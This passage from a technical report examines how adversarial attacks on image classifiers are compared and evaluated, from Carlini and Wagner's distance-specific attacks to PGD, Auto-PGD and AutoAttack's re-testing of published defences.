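Defence B is ten points more robust, but Defence A appears to be ahead by nine. If C is the accuracy without an attack, R the true robust accuracy and s the share of vulnerable inputs that the attack finds, then

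reported accuracy = R + (1 − s)(C − R).

The second term is the share of all inputs that are vulnerable but survive the attack. Uesato and colleagues call the difference between a model's true and measured risk its "obscurity" to the attack. Here it is 24 points for Defence A and 5 for Defence B. The attack would have to find more than 75% of A's vulnerable inputs before A's reported accuracy fell below B's. A failed attack is also weaker evidence of robustness for A than for B, because only 56% of the inputs that survive are truly robust for A (30 out of 54), compared with 89% for B (40 out of 45).

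Stronger attacks have reversed published rankings of defences. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Uesato and colleagues list original robust accuracies of 75% for PixelDefend and 47% for an adversarially trained network. Their stronger attack reduced PixelDefend's accuracy to below 10%. For the adversarially trained network, the lowest accuracy that Brendel and colleagues cite from other work is 44.71%.

Minimum distances can mislead in the same way. Under Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack, the adversarially trained MNIST network looked more robust than a network trained for provable robustness, with a median distance of 3.24 compared with 2.78. Under Brendel and colleagues' attack, the medians were 1.15 and 1.62, which reversed the ranking.

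Even the new rankings compare upper bounds on robust accuracy. To prove that one model is more robust than another, a tester needs to show that the first model's certified accuracy exceeds the second's accuracy under attack on the same test images. For example, the student network's certified accuracy of 35.84% exceeds PixelDefend's 10% under attack, although the two evaluations may not have used exactly the same images.

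### Why every attack must fail

A model is robust on an input only if no permitted perturbation changes the model's prediction. If one attack succeeds, the model is not robust on that input, even if every other attack failed. A tester who runs several attacks should therefore count the model as robust on an input only if it classifies the unperturbed input correctly and every attack fails.

Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, calls this method attack bundling and contrasts it with two common ways of reporting results. Some papers list the result for each attack and leave readers with the impression that surviving most of them is good. Others report only the most successful attack. Both can overstate robustness, as in this example with four images and three attacks:

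| Image | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Attack 3 | Robust against all three? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | fooled | correct | correct | no |
| 2 | correct | fooled | correct | no |
| 3 | correct | fooled | fooled | no |
| 4 | correct | correct | correct | yes |
| Accuracy | 75% | 50% | 75% | 25% |

Accuracy is 67% when averaged over the three attacks, 50% under the most successful single attack, and 25% by the per-input count. The average describes an attacker who picks an attack at random and uses it whether or not it works. Adding weak attacks to the average also makes a model look more robust. In one of Goodfellow's illustrations, three attacks produce error rates of 3%, 11% and 99%, an average of about 38%. Adding seven more attacks with an error rate of 3% would reduce the average to about 13%, although the model would be just as easy to fool.

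Reporting the most successful attack avoids that problem but still assumes that the attacker must use the same method on every image. To calculate the per-input figure, let c(a, x) be 1 if the model classifies input x correctly after attack a, and 0 if it doesn't. Then

robust accuracy against the pool = mean over x of [minimum over a of c(a, x)].

Averaging accuracy over the inputs for each attack, then taking the minimum, gives the accuracy under the most successful single attack, which is never lower than the per-input figure. Goodfellow gives an example where the two differ widely. If there are n attacks and n images, and each attack fools the model on just one image, different for each attack, then every attack has an error rate of 1/n. But an attacker who can choose the attack for each image can fool the model on all n. With 100 images, the tester would report 99% accuracy when the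 true figure is zero.

For minimum-norm attacks, the same rule means keeping the smallest distance that any attack finds for each input. Carlini and colleagues note that the most successful single attack often comes close to this per-input result. They still recommend reporting the per-input result, partly because it prevents inconclusive comparisons in which one defence does better against attack X and another against attack Y.

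Adding an attack lowers the per-input figure only if it succeeds on inputs where the others failed. Suppose that, for Defences A and B, another attack finds half of the vulnerable inputs that the original attack missed on each model. The reported accuracies fall to 42% for A and 42.5% for B, which just corrects the ranking. If the new attack succeeds only on inputs where the original attack already did, the figures stay at 54% and 45%.

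The per-input rule assumes that an attacker can try several attacks on an image and then use the best result. A white-box attacker can do this on a private copy of the model, but Goodfellow points out that an attacker who doesn't know the starting image in advance may have too little time. If the model uses randomness, an adversarial image that works once may fail when the attacker submits it again, so he suggests running each candidate image through the model several times and choosing the one with the best average result.

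## Carlini and Wagner's three attacks, one for each distance

By 2016, attacks had been published for all three distances, but different groups had built them in unrelated ways. Carlini and Wagner replaced them with a single method, which they adapted to each distance. They wanted stronger attacks to test defensive distillation, which stopped the older attacks but not theirs. They also compared the old and new attacks on undefended networks.

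### The attacks to beat in 2016

Researchers call Szegedy and colleagues' attack L-BFGS, after the optimisation algorithm it uses. To find a small L2 perturbation r that produces a chosen wrong label t, it minimises

c · ‖r‖ + loss(x + r, t)

while keeping all pixel values between 0 and 1. The loss is usually cross-entropy, −log F(x + r)ₜ, which falls as the network gives t a higher probability. The constant c sets the price of distance. If c is too high, the search barely leaves the original image. If it is too low, the search reaches the label but goes further than necessary. The attack therefore repeats the search with different values of c. It would find the exact minimum if the loss were convex, but the losses of neural networks are not.

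Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, found a faster way to small L2 perturbations. They start from a two-class model with a linear score f(x) = w · x + b, whose sign determines the label. The decision boundary is then flat, and the shortest perturbation that reaches it is

r = −f(x) · w / ‖w‖²

If f(x) = 2.5 and w = (3, 4), then ‖w‖ = 5 and r = (−0.3, −0.4), an L2 distance of 0.5. With more than two classes, the attack calculates this distance for each wrong class and moves toward the nearest. Because a neural network isn't linear, DeepFool approximates it as linear around the current image, takes a step, and repeats until the label changes, which usually took fewer than three steps. It then multiplies the perturbation by 1.02 to push the image across the boundary. DeepFool is untargeted, and it can miss the nearest adversarial example because each step relies on an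 approximation.

On a small CIFAR-10 network, DeepFool's average perturbation was 3.0% of the image's L2 length, compared with 3.9% for L-BFGS and 13% for the fast gradient sign method, the one-step attack from the panda example. DeepFool took 0.22 seconds per image and L-BFGS more than 7. The comparison with fast gradient sign is unfair because that method limits L-infinity rather than L2 distance. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also used the same ε for every image, the smallest that fooled the network on 90% of them, so fast gradient sign changed easy images as much as hard ones. DeepFool could stop at a different distance for each image.

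For L-infinity, the main attacks were fast gradient sign and an iterative version of it. Fast gradient sign is optimal for a linear score, but on a neural network the gradient may change direction well before the image has moved by ε. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, therefore took many small steps of size α and recalculated the gradient after each one. For a chosen label t, one step is

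x′ ← clip(x′ − α · sign(∇ loss(x′, t)))

The clip operation brings any value that has moved too far back to within ε of the original and keeps all values in the valid pixel range. Kurakin and colleagues set α to one grey level and took 10 steps for ε = 8 grey levels. Unlike a single step, multiple steps allow a pixel that first gets brighter to get darker later if the new gradient points toward a darker value.

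They tested both methods on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. The fast gradient sign method halved the network's accuracy even at the smallest ε, two grey levels, but raising ε to 32 levels hardly reduced it further. The iterative attacks fooled the network more often and left the pictures easier to recognise.

The L0 baseline was JSMA, the saliency map attack from Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning*. It changes two pixels at a time. For each pair, it calculates α (not the step size above), the rate at which the target's logit rises when both pixels get brighter, and β, the combined rate for all other logits. Among pairs with α > 0 and β < 0, it picks the one with the largest −αβ. It sets both pixels to their maximum, then repeats the search without them. The attack stops when the network outputs the target label or the number of changed pixels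 reaches a set limit.

Single pixels rarely satisfy both conditions. Suppose one pixel has α = 4 and β = 1, and another has α = −1 and β = −3. Neither qualifies alone, but together they have α = 3 and β = −2, for a score of 6. Papernot and colleagues attacked 10,000 MNIST test digits, targeting each of the nine wrong labels for every digit, and succeeded 97.05% of the time. On average, the successful attacks changed 4.03% of the 784 pixels, or about 32.

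### Replacing the label with an objective

Carlini and Wagner start from the same problem as L-BFGS. A label is hard to optimise because it stays constant as the image changes and then switches abruptly, so it gives gradient descent no direction to follow. They replace it with an objective f that is zero or less exactly when the network outputs t, and minimise

‖r‖ + c · f(x + r)

Here, c multiplies the objective instead of the distance, so a larger c makes the search care more about the label.

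Many functions could serve as f. Carlini and Wagner tried seven, each on 1,000 random MNIST cases. The table gives their L2 results for randomly chosen target labels. The average distances cover only successful attacks.

| Objective | What it measures | Average L2 distance | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | Cross-entropy loss on the target | 4.35 | 100% |
| f₂ | How far the target's probability trails the highest other probability | 3.22 | 44% |
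| f₃ | A smoothed version of f₂ | 3.47 | 44% |
| f₄ | How far the target's probability falls short of 0.5 | 4.03 | 55% |
| f₅ | A logarithm of the target's probability | 3.58 | 100% |
| f₆ | How far the target's logit trails the highest other logit | 3.47 | 100% |
| f₇ | A smoothed version of f₆ | 3.53 | 100% |

The printed formulas for f₁ and f₅ contain slips, so this report describes the functions that were apparently intended. As printed, f₁ is lowest when the target class is least likely, and f₅ takes the logarithm of a number that is never positive.

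Carlini and Wagner chose f₆, the logit difference:

f₆(x′) = max(highest other logit − Z(x′)ₜ, 0)

If the target's logit is 1 and the highest other logit is 5, f₆ is 4. It falls to zero when the two logits are equal and stays at zero if the target's is higher.

The distance for f₂ looks better than the one for f₆, but f₂ failed on more than half of the cases, and those were probably the harder ones. For the hardest target label of each image, f₂'s average distance fell to 2.93 and its success rate to 18%, compared with 6.03 and 100% for f₆. The f₂ average fell because the difficult cases, where the attack failed, were not counted.

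Carlini and Wagner explain the failures of the probability-based objectives by following a straight line from an original image to an adversarial one. Along this line, the target's logit rises almost linearly, with correlations above 0.9 in their tests on 1,000 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10. The softmax turns this steady rise into an S-shaped probability curve, which is almost flat at first and then climbs steeply.

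No single value of the constant c works for both parts of that curve. At the original image, a tiny step changes the distance much more than it changes the probability, so the search moves only if c is larger than the inverse of the gradient. Carlini and Wagner measured average gradients of about 2⁻²⁰ at the original image and 2⁻¹ at the nearest adversarial example. A c large enough to start the search is therefore about a million times too large by the end, when the search moves quickly towards the target label and distance has almost no effect. For f₄, the average c that the attack needed was about a million. A logit difference has a fairly steady slope, so one value of c works throughout.

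The case against cross-entropy is weaker than Carlini and Wagner suggest. They call it the worst objective and report a factor of three between the best and worst. In their results, attacks using cross-entropy always succeeded, with distances only about 25% larger than those of f₆. A factor of three appears for f₄, which had an average distance of 6.52 in one setting with the easiest target labels, compared with 2.18 for f₆.

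Their explanation also fits cross-entropy poorly. The slope of −log Fₜ with respect to the target's logit is −(1 − Fₜ), which is close to −1 when the target is very unlikely, so the loss gives a strong signal from the start. Apart from a constant, f₇ is the cross-entropy for a two-class choice between the target and the other class with the largest logit, and it did nearly as well as f₆. The experiment shows clearly that raw probabilities make a poor objective, but it gives only modest evidence that the logit difference is better than cross-entropy.

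### Keeping pixels valid and choosing c

The search must also keep every pixel value between 0 and 1. One option, projected gradient descent, clips any value outside this range after each step. This can disrupt optimisers such as Adam, which base each step partly on earlier ones. Another option lets the values leave the range but clips them inside the objective. A value can then drift so far above 1 that small changes to it don't affect the objective, so its gradient is zero and can't be used to bring it back.

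Carlini and Wagner chose a change of variables. They optimise a new variable wᵢ for each pixel value and set

x′ᵢ = ½(tanh(wᵢ) + 1)

The tanh function always lies between −1 and 1, so x′ᵢ lies between 0 and 1 for any wᵢ. If wᵢ is 0, the pixel value is 0.5, and if wᵢ is 3, it is about 0.998. Since wᵢ needs no bounds, any standard optimiser will work.

This choice mattered less than the objective. With f₆ and random target labels, the average distance was 3.47 with tanh, 3.41 with projection and 4.11 with the clipped objective. Projection therefore did slightly better than tanh, the method Carlini and Wagner adopted. *Feature Squeezing* (2017), a paper on detecting adversarial examples, attributes the attack's small perturbations to the logit-based objective, the change of variables and the search for c together. Judging by these measurements, tanh by itself seems to have contributed little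 compared with projection.

The role of c is easiest to see in a simplified example. Suppose that the target's logit trails by 4 and that each unit of L2 distance closes the gap by 2. The attack must then move the image by 2 units. With squared distance, as in the final L2 attack, it minimises

ρ² + c · max(4 − 2ρ, 0)

where ρ is the distance moved. If c = 1, the minimum is at ρ = 1, where the target still trails by 2, so the attack fails. If c = 2, the minimum is at ρ = 2, exactly on the boundary. Larger values of c give the same answer, because f₆ is zero beyond the boundary and only distance counts there. Cross-entropy behaves differently, since it continues to reward confidence after the label has changed. With two classes and c = 10, it would put the minimum at about ρ = 2.5, a quarter further than necessary.

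On real networks, a large c makes the attack worse even with f₆, because the first steps go wherever the objective falls fastest and the search may end up near a distant part of the boundary. Carlini and Wagner tried values from 0.01 to 100 on MNIST. The attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1, and with c above 1 it always succeeded but found larger perturbations. They therefore use the smallest c that works. The distance found this way was within 5% of the distance at the best c in 70% of cases, and within 30% in 98%.

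To compare objectives, Carlini and Wagner used 20 rounds of binary search over c with 10,000 steps of Adam each, or 200,000 steps for one image and one target label. A much shorter search would usually have been enough, because in 92% of cases Adam came within 5% of its final result after 1,000 steps.

### The L2 attack

The L2 attack uses these parts directly. For a chosen target label t, it searches for the values of w that minimise

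‖x′ − x‖² + c · f(x′), with x′ = ½(tanh(w) + 1)

The attack repeats the search for different values of c and keeps the closest adversarial example. Because gradient descent can settle in a local minimum, the attack can restart from random points in a ball around the original image, with a radius equal to the smallest adversarial distance found so far. Finally, it rounds the pixel values and adjusts the image if rounding has stopped it from being adversarial.

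The final version of f replaces the zero in f₆ with −κ, so f keeps falling until the target's logit leads by κ. With κ = 0, the setting Carlini and Wagner used to measure minimum distances, f stops falling at the boundary. A larger κ produces images that are further from the original but more likely to fool other networks. Carlini and Wagner trained two MNIST networks on separate halves of the data, attacked one and tested the images on the other. The share that transferred rose steadily with κ and was close to 100% at about κ = 20.

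### The L0 attack

Gradient descent can't minimise L0 distance directly, because small adjustments leave the count the same. The attack instead starts with permission to change every pixel and takes that permission away step by step:

1. Run the L2 attack, changing only the pixels still allowed to change.
2. For each of these pixels, multiply its change by the gradient of f at the adversarial image. The result estimates how much the pixel contributed to the attack.
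3. Freeze the pixel that contributed least at its original value.
4. Repeat until the L2 attack fails, and return the last image that worked.

The gradient matters because a large change to a pixel may have little effect on f. Suppose one pixel changed by 0.4 where f has a slope of 0.1, and another changed by 0.05 where f has a slope of 4. They contribute 0.04 and 0.2, so the attack freezes the first pixel even though it changed eight times as much. When Carlini and Wagner instead froze the pixel with the smallest change, the final number of changed pixels was 1.5 times higher.

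JSMA builds up a set of changed pixels and never reverses a choice. Carlini and Wagner's attack instead starts with all the pixels and freezes some in each round, and it can readjust all the remaining ones each time. It is still greedy, because it never unfreezes a pixel. It might end with 12 pixels and be unable to drop any of them, even though a different set of 8 would also have worked.

The attack typically froze all but about 16 of an MNIST digit's 784 pixels, which would take more than 750 rounds at one pixel per round. It saves time by starting each round from the previous round's solution, which is usually close to the new one. It also uses a simpler search for c, starting at a very low value, such as 10⁻⁴, and doubling it until the L2 attack succeeds. The paper gives 10¹⁰ as an example of when to give up, but the released code, *l0 attack*, stops at 2 × 10⁶, so a tester who uses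 the code may run a slightly different attack.

### The L-infinity attack

L-infinity distance has a gradient almost everywhere, but the gradient acts only on the pixel value that has changed the most. Suppose that two pixel values have changed by 0.50 and 0.49. The distance term reduces the first change but has no effect on the second, which the objective f may increase. After one step, the changes might be 0.48 and 0.50. The distance term now affects only the second change, so the first can grow again. The search can alternate between these two states without making progress.

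Carlini and Wagner replaced the maximum with a penalty on every change above a threshold τ:

minimise c · f(x + r) + Σᵢ max(|rᵢ| − τ, 0)

Carlini and Wagner print the formula without absolute value signs, but large decreases have to count as well. With τ = 0.45, both changes in the example are penalized, and the search reduces them together. Changes below the threshold add no penalty, which is consistent with an L-infinity budget.

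The threshold τ starts at 1. If the search finds an adversarial image in which every change is below τ, the attack multiplies τ by 0.9 and continues from that image; otherwise it stops. Reaching 0.013, the typical distance on CIFAR-10, takes about 41 reductions. The 10% steps limit the attack's precision somewhat, because it may succeed at one threshold, fail at the next and never test the values in between.

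### The design of the comparison

Carlini and Wagner ran each attack on the first 1,000 test images of MNIST and of CIFAR-10, and on 1,000 ImageNet images that the Inception v3 network had classified correctly. They trained the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks themselves, reaching accuracies of 99.5% and 80%. The CIFAR-10 accuracy was well below the best result at the time, about 95%, because they copied the network design from the original work on defensive distillation.

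Carlini and Wagner targeted all of their own attacks at a random wrong label (the average case), the wrong label that was easiest to reach (the best case) or the one that was hardest to reach (the worst case). On ImageNet, they approximated the easiest and hardest labels by trying 100 of the 1,000 classes. DeepFool can't target a specific label, so they compared it only with their best-case results.

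To make the comparison fair to the fixed-budget attacks, fast gradient sign and iterative gradient sign, Carlini and Wagner searched for the smallest ε that worked on each image. Both attacks need an ε in advance, and a single value for all images would have put them at a disadvantage, as it did in the DeepFool comparison. The search turned both into minimum-norm attacks. Carlini and Wagner counted any attack that produced the target label as a success, however large the change.

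Carlini and Wagner ran two versions of JSMA. JSMA-Z calculates its scores from the logits, as described above, and JSMA-F calculates them from the softmax probabilities. Neither could run on ImageNet, because checking every pair of colour values in images of that size would take about 2³⁶ operations per step. When they removed the search over pairs, JSMA's success rate fell sharply.

### The results

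The average distances for a random target label were as follows. Where an attack succeeded less than 100% of the time, a percentage gives its success rate, and the average covers only the successes.

| Distance | Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Carlini and Wagner | 16 | 13 | 410 |
| L0 | JSMA-Z | 56 | 58 | could not run |
| L0 | JSMA-F | 45 | 110 | could not run |
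| L2 | Carlini and Wagner | 1.76 | 0.33 | 0.96 |
| L-infinity | Carlini and Wagner | 0.16 | 0.013 | 0.006 |
| L-infinity | Fast gradient sign | 0.26 (42%) | 0.029 (51%) | 0.064 (2%) |
| L-infinity | Iterative gradient sign | 0.19 | 0.014 | 0.01 (99%) |

The L0 attack improved the most on earlier attacks. On CIFAR-10, it changed 13 pixels on average, compared with 58 for JSMA-Z and 110 for JSMA-F. It is unclear from the published results whether these figures count pixels or colour values. Even if the 58 changes were colour values and fell in complete groups of three, they would cover about 19 pixels, still more than 13. This ambiguity doesn't apply to MNIST, where images are grey-scale and the L0 attack changed about a third as many pixels as JSMA.

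Carlini and Wagner's L-infinity attack had only a small advantage over iterative gradient sign, except on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, the distances were 0.013 for their attack and 0.014 for iterative gradient sign, or about 3.3 and 3.6 grey levels. Fast gradient sign did much worse, and its averages make it look better than it was because they exclude the images on which it failed.

Average-case results include no older L2 attack, since DeepFool is untargeted. The comparison with DeepFool therefore depends on the best-case results:

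| Distance | Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Carlini and Wagner | 8.5 | 5.9 | 48 |
| L0 | Better JSMA version | 17 | 20 | could not run |
| L2 | Carlini and Wagner | 1.36 | 0.17 | 0.32 |
| L2 | DeepFool | 2.11 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| L-infinity | Carlini and Wagner | 0.13 | 0.0092 | 0.004 |
| L-infinity | Fast gradient sign | 0.22 | 0.015 (99%) | 0.004 |
| L-infinity | Iterative gradient sign | 0.14 | 0.0078 | 0.004 |

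On CIFAR-10, DeepFool's average L2 distance was 0.85, five times the new attack's 0.17. Part of this gap may come from images that the network already misclassified. Carlini and Wagner note that if a network is only 80% accurate, the best-case attack needs no change for the other 20% of images. DeepFool as published moves each image away from whatever label the network gives it, so it would still have changed those images. If the 0.17 average includes 20% zeros, the average for the other images is about 0.21, a quarter of DeepFool's.

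Carlini and Wagner also repeated an experiment by Papernot and colleagues, which started from a completely black image and changed it until the network classified it as each digit. With the new attacks, none of the target digits was recognisable, so the network did not need the shapes that people recognise as digits. The JSMA images alone might suggest that the network responds to roughly the same shapes as people do, because a person could clearly recognise the target digit for 0, 2, 3 and 5.

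### Testing the claim of "never worse"

In their abstract, Carlini and Wagner describe their attacks as often much more effective than earlier ones and "never worse". Their results contradict the second claim in one case. For the easiest target labels on CIFAR-10, iterative gradient sign reached an average L-infinity distance of 0.0078, about 15% below the 0.0092 of their attack. Both attacks always succeeded, so the difference can't come from leaving failed attempts out of the averages.

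The gap is less than half a grey level, and the coarse reduction of τ may account for part of it. A tester who wants the smallest distance on each image would still need both attacks. On ImageNet, all three L-infinity attacks tied at 0.004 when any wrong label counted as a success.

Two of their other claims go slightly beyond the data. They report that their L0 and L2 attacks reduced distances by a factor of 2 to 10, but on MNIST their L2 attack improved on DeepFool by a factor of about 1.6. They also claim that on ImageNet they could produce any desired label by flipping only the lowest bit of each pixel value, a change of one grey level, or 0.004. Their average distance was 0.004 for the easiest labels, but 0.006 for random labels and 0.01 for the hardest, so many targeted attacks must have needed changes of two or more levels.

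Carlini and Wagner's attacks had the clearest advantage on difficult targets. For the hardest labels on ImageNet, their L-infinity attack succeeded every time with an average distance of 0.01, while iterative gradient sign succeeded 98% of the time with an average of 0.03, and fast gradient sign never succeeded. In the worst case on CIFAR-10, their L0 attack changed 24 pixels on average and JSMA-Z changed 150.

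All these figures are averages, and Carlini and Wagner don't report for how many images each attack found the closest example. An attack with a lower average distance can still find a more distant example than another attack on many images.

### What the comparison held equal

The comparison tested the attacks on the same networks and images, under the same distance metric and, except for DeepFool, with the same rule for choosing the target label. It also let every attack use a separate distance for each image. Earlier results for JSMA show how much such conditions matter. Papernot and colleagues reported that it changed about 32 pixels on average on MNIST, while Carlini and Wagner measured 45 to 56. The networks differed, and Papernot and colleagues had capped the number of changed pixels and averaged only over successes, which excluded the cases that needed the most changes.

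Carlini and Wagner estimate that their L2 and L-infinity attacks were typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier ones, though only about 10 times slower than iterative gradient sign. Their L0 attack was 2 to 10 times slower than JSMA, which they had first made 50 times faster. They give no exact times because they had programmed only some of the attacks to process hundreds of images in parallel. No attack took more than a few minutes per image, so an attacker could use any of them. Time matters more to a developer who wants to run an attack repeatedly during training. Combey, Loison and colleagues (2020), in *Probabilistic Jacobian-based Saliency Maps Attacks*, later improved JSMA for such uses. Their versions were more than 50 times faster than Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack on CIFAR-10 and, in some cases, competitive with it.

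Extra time would not have helped all the older attacks. DeepFool stops as soon as the label changes, so it cannot use a larger query budget unless someone redesigns it. Iterative gradient sign could have used more steps, smaller steps or several random starting points. Carlini and Wagner fixed the step size for iterative gradient sign at 1/256, about one grey level. At the distances this attack found on CIFAR-10, an image could move from the original to the edge of the permitted range in about four steps. For the easiest ImageNet labels, it could do so in one. Carlini and Wagner's small L-infinity advantage on CIFAR-10 might therefore have disappeared against a better-tuned version of iterative gradient sign.

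Carlini and Wagner chose their objective by testing seven candidates on MNIST and CIFAR-10, while the gradient sign attacks used the loss function from earlier work. The comparison shows which complete attack found smaller perturbations, but not how much of the improvement came from the objective and how much from the longer search.

The results omit two published attacks, L-BFGS and the L-infinity version of DeepFool. Carlini and Wagner left L-BFGS out of the tables after describing DeepFool as better at finding close adversarial examples. The L-infinity version of DeepFool takes the same kind of linear step as the original but changes every pixel value by an equal amount. On the small CIFAR-10 network, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues reported an average L-infinity distance, relative to the largest pixel value in the image, of 0.015 for this version and 0.028 for fast gradient sign. They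 again used one ε for all images with fast gradient sign, so the gap probably overstates DeepFool's advantage. Still, the L-infinity version could have been a serious competitor in the best case, where Carlini and Wagner's attack had its only clear loss.

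## The strongest attacks developed since, distance by distance

Carlini and Wagner's attacks were slow because they had to search for the constant c, and they needed tuning for each model. The gradient sign attacks were faster, but they required choosing a step size, and a bad choice made a model look robust. Most later attacks remove one of these two problems. Some also deal with models whose gradients give the attacker no useful direction.

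### L-infinity: random starts and an automatic step size

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the iterative gradient sign method with a random start. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) start from a random point within ε of the original image and then take the same small, clipped steps, each in the direction that raises the loss on the correct label. A single run from the original image finds only one local maximum of the loss, so a tester can restart PGD from many random points and keep the best result.

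Mądry and colleagues tested how much the starting point matters by running PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images. The runs ended at widely separated points, but the final losses were very similar, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would find much better maxima than PGD, and that a network trained to resist PGD would therefore resist all such attacks. The networks they trained this way kept more than 89% accuracy on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10 against their strongest attacks.

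PGD still has a fixed step size. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found that its loss stops improving after a few steps unless the step size is extremely small, and a very small step size doesn't give better results either. Their Auto-PGD chooses the step size itself. Each update takes a PGD step to a point z and mixes it with the previous movement:

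x⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = Π(x⁽ᵏ⁾ + 0.75 · (z − x⁽ᵏ⁾) + 0.25 · (x⁽ᵏ⁾ − x⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾))

Here Π moves the result back to the nearest permitted image, which under L-infinity only requires clipping each value.

The step size starts at 2ε, the full width of the permitted range. At fixed checkpoints, the attack halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or if the best loss hasn't improved since then and the step size wasn't reduced last time. After each halving, the search resumes from the best point so far. With 100 steps, the checkpoints fall at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99, so the attack explores widely at first and then refines its result. The tester sets only the number of steps.

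### A loss that ignores the scale of the logits

Cross-entropy can fail completely in an untargeted attack. Its gradient with respect to the image is

−(1 − p_y) · ∇z_y + Σ pᵢ · ∇zᵢ, summed over the wrong classes i

where z are the logits and p the softmax probabilities. If the model is almost certain of the correct label, p_y is close to 1, every other pᵢ is close to 0, and the gradient nearly vanishes. A targeted attack with cross-entropy avoids this at the start of the search.

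A developer can cause this failure without changing any predictions. Suppose the logits are 5, 3 and 1, with the correct class first. Multiplying them all by 100 leaves the ranking the same, but the second class's probability falls from about 0.12 to about 10⁻⁸⁷. Standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds that to zero, so the computed gradient is zero and PGD can't update the input.

Croce and Hein replaced cross-entropy with the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

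DLR = −(z_y − highest other logit) / (highest logit − third-highest logit)

For logits of 5, 3 and 1, this gives −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5, and for 500, 300 and 100 it gives −200/400, also −0.5. Multiplying the logits by a constant scales the numerator and denominator equally, and an added constant cancels out in both differences. The denominator uses the third-highest logit because, with the second-highest, the ratio would be −1 for every correctly classified image and would give the attack no direction. Carlini and Wagner's logit difference also avoids the vanishing probabilities, but it scales with the logits.

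The effect is large on a CIFAR-10 defence by Atzmon and colleagues, which classifies 81.30% of unmodified images correctly. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy reduced its accuracy only to 79.67%, while a targeted version with DLR reduced it to 41.16%. Dividing the model's logits by a constant also made ordinary PGD with cross-entropy much more effective, which confirms that their scale was the problem.

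Croce and Hein compared the losses and step-size rules on 43 models trained for L-infinity robustness. The table gives the average robust accuracy, where lower means a stronger attack. The PGD row shows the one of six fixed-step versions that did best most often.

| Attack | Cross-entropy | Logit difference | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, fixed step size | 54.84% | 50.42% | 50.47% |
| Auto-PGD | 54.00% | 49.46% | 48.53% |

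Replacing cross-entropy lowered the average by 4 to 6 points, compared with 1 to 2 points for the automatic step size. Carlini and Wagner's older logit difference would have provided most of the gain from changing the loss. DLR's advantage is that it fails less badly, since on individual models it was at most 5 points worse than the logit difference and up to 21 points better. On models trained for L2 robustness, the choice of loss made little difference.

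### AutoAttack and the re-test of published defences

Croce and Hein combined Auto-PGD with two existing attacks to form AutoAttack, which has no settings for the tester to choose:

| Component | How it searches | Budget per image |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD with cross-entropy | Untargeted, within ε | 100 steps |
| Auto-PGD with targeted DLR | Within ε, for each of the nine highest-scoring wrong labels | 9 × 100 steps |
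| Fast Adaptive Boundary (FAB), targeted | For the smallest perturbation, treating the decision boundary as locally flat | 9 × 100 steps |
| Square Attack | Random changes within ε, using the model's output scores but no gradients | 5,000 queries |

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. The attacks are deliberately different, so a defence that disables one is less likely to disable the rest. Square Attack, for example, still works if the gradients are useless.

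Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models from recent conference papers. For 48 of them, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported, by more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for 8. For the other model, the two figures differed by only 0.03 points, and its developers had used PGD with 180 restarts of 200 steps each. The table shows two networks by Mądry et al. and defences by Pang et al., Xiao et al. and Chan et al. All figures are percentages, and the last three rows are CIFAR-10 defences.

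| Defence | No attack | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | FAB | Square | AutoAttack | Original paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry, MNIST | 98.53 | 90.57 | 90.57 | 93.69 | 88.56 | 88.50 | 89.62 |
| Mądry, CIFAR-10 | 87.14 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 | 47.04 |
| Pang | 93.52 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 | 31.4 |
| Xiao | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 | 52.4 |
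| Chan | 93.79 | 2.06 | 0.53 | 58.13 | 71.43 | 0.26 | 15.5 |

The robust accuracies that Mądry and colleagues claimed fell by only one and three points. Their conjecture about PGD held up fairly well on their own networks, but PGD wasn't a reliable test of other defences. On Pang and colleagues' model, Auto-PGD with cross-entropy found adversarial examples for almost none of the images, while the DLR version found one for every image.

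The targeted DLR attack was the most dependable component. Model accuracy under it was never more than 12 points higher than under the best single attack, while for each of the other three the gap was at least 59 points on some model. On MNIST, however, Square Attack lowered accuracy below the reported figure for all nine defences and was usually the strongest component, even though it uses no gradients.

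AutoAttack also reduced accuracy below the reported figure in all nine tests of randomized defences, by more than 10 points in seven. These defences give different outputs for the same image, so Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients before each Auto-PGD step. They left out FAB because it stops at the decision boundary, where a small random variation can restore the correct label.

Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences and did not claim that it was the strongest possible attack. Newer attacks continue to appear, such as the white-box method in *SDM* (2026), but AutoAttack remains the common reference. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes it as the standard tool of RobustBench, and *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) uses it because its settings are fixed and its attacks are diverse.

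Some testers shorten AutoAttack. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026), for example, leaves out FAB on the grounds that it is much less effective, cuts the steps from 100 to 40 and uses a quarter of the CIFAR test images. FAB is rarely the strongest component, but in the 2020 results it was the strongest on five CIFAR-10 models. Results from the shortened version can still be used to compare models within one paper, but the robust accuracy may be higher than the full AutoAttack would give.

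### L2: separating direction from length

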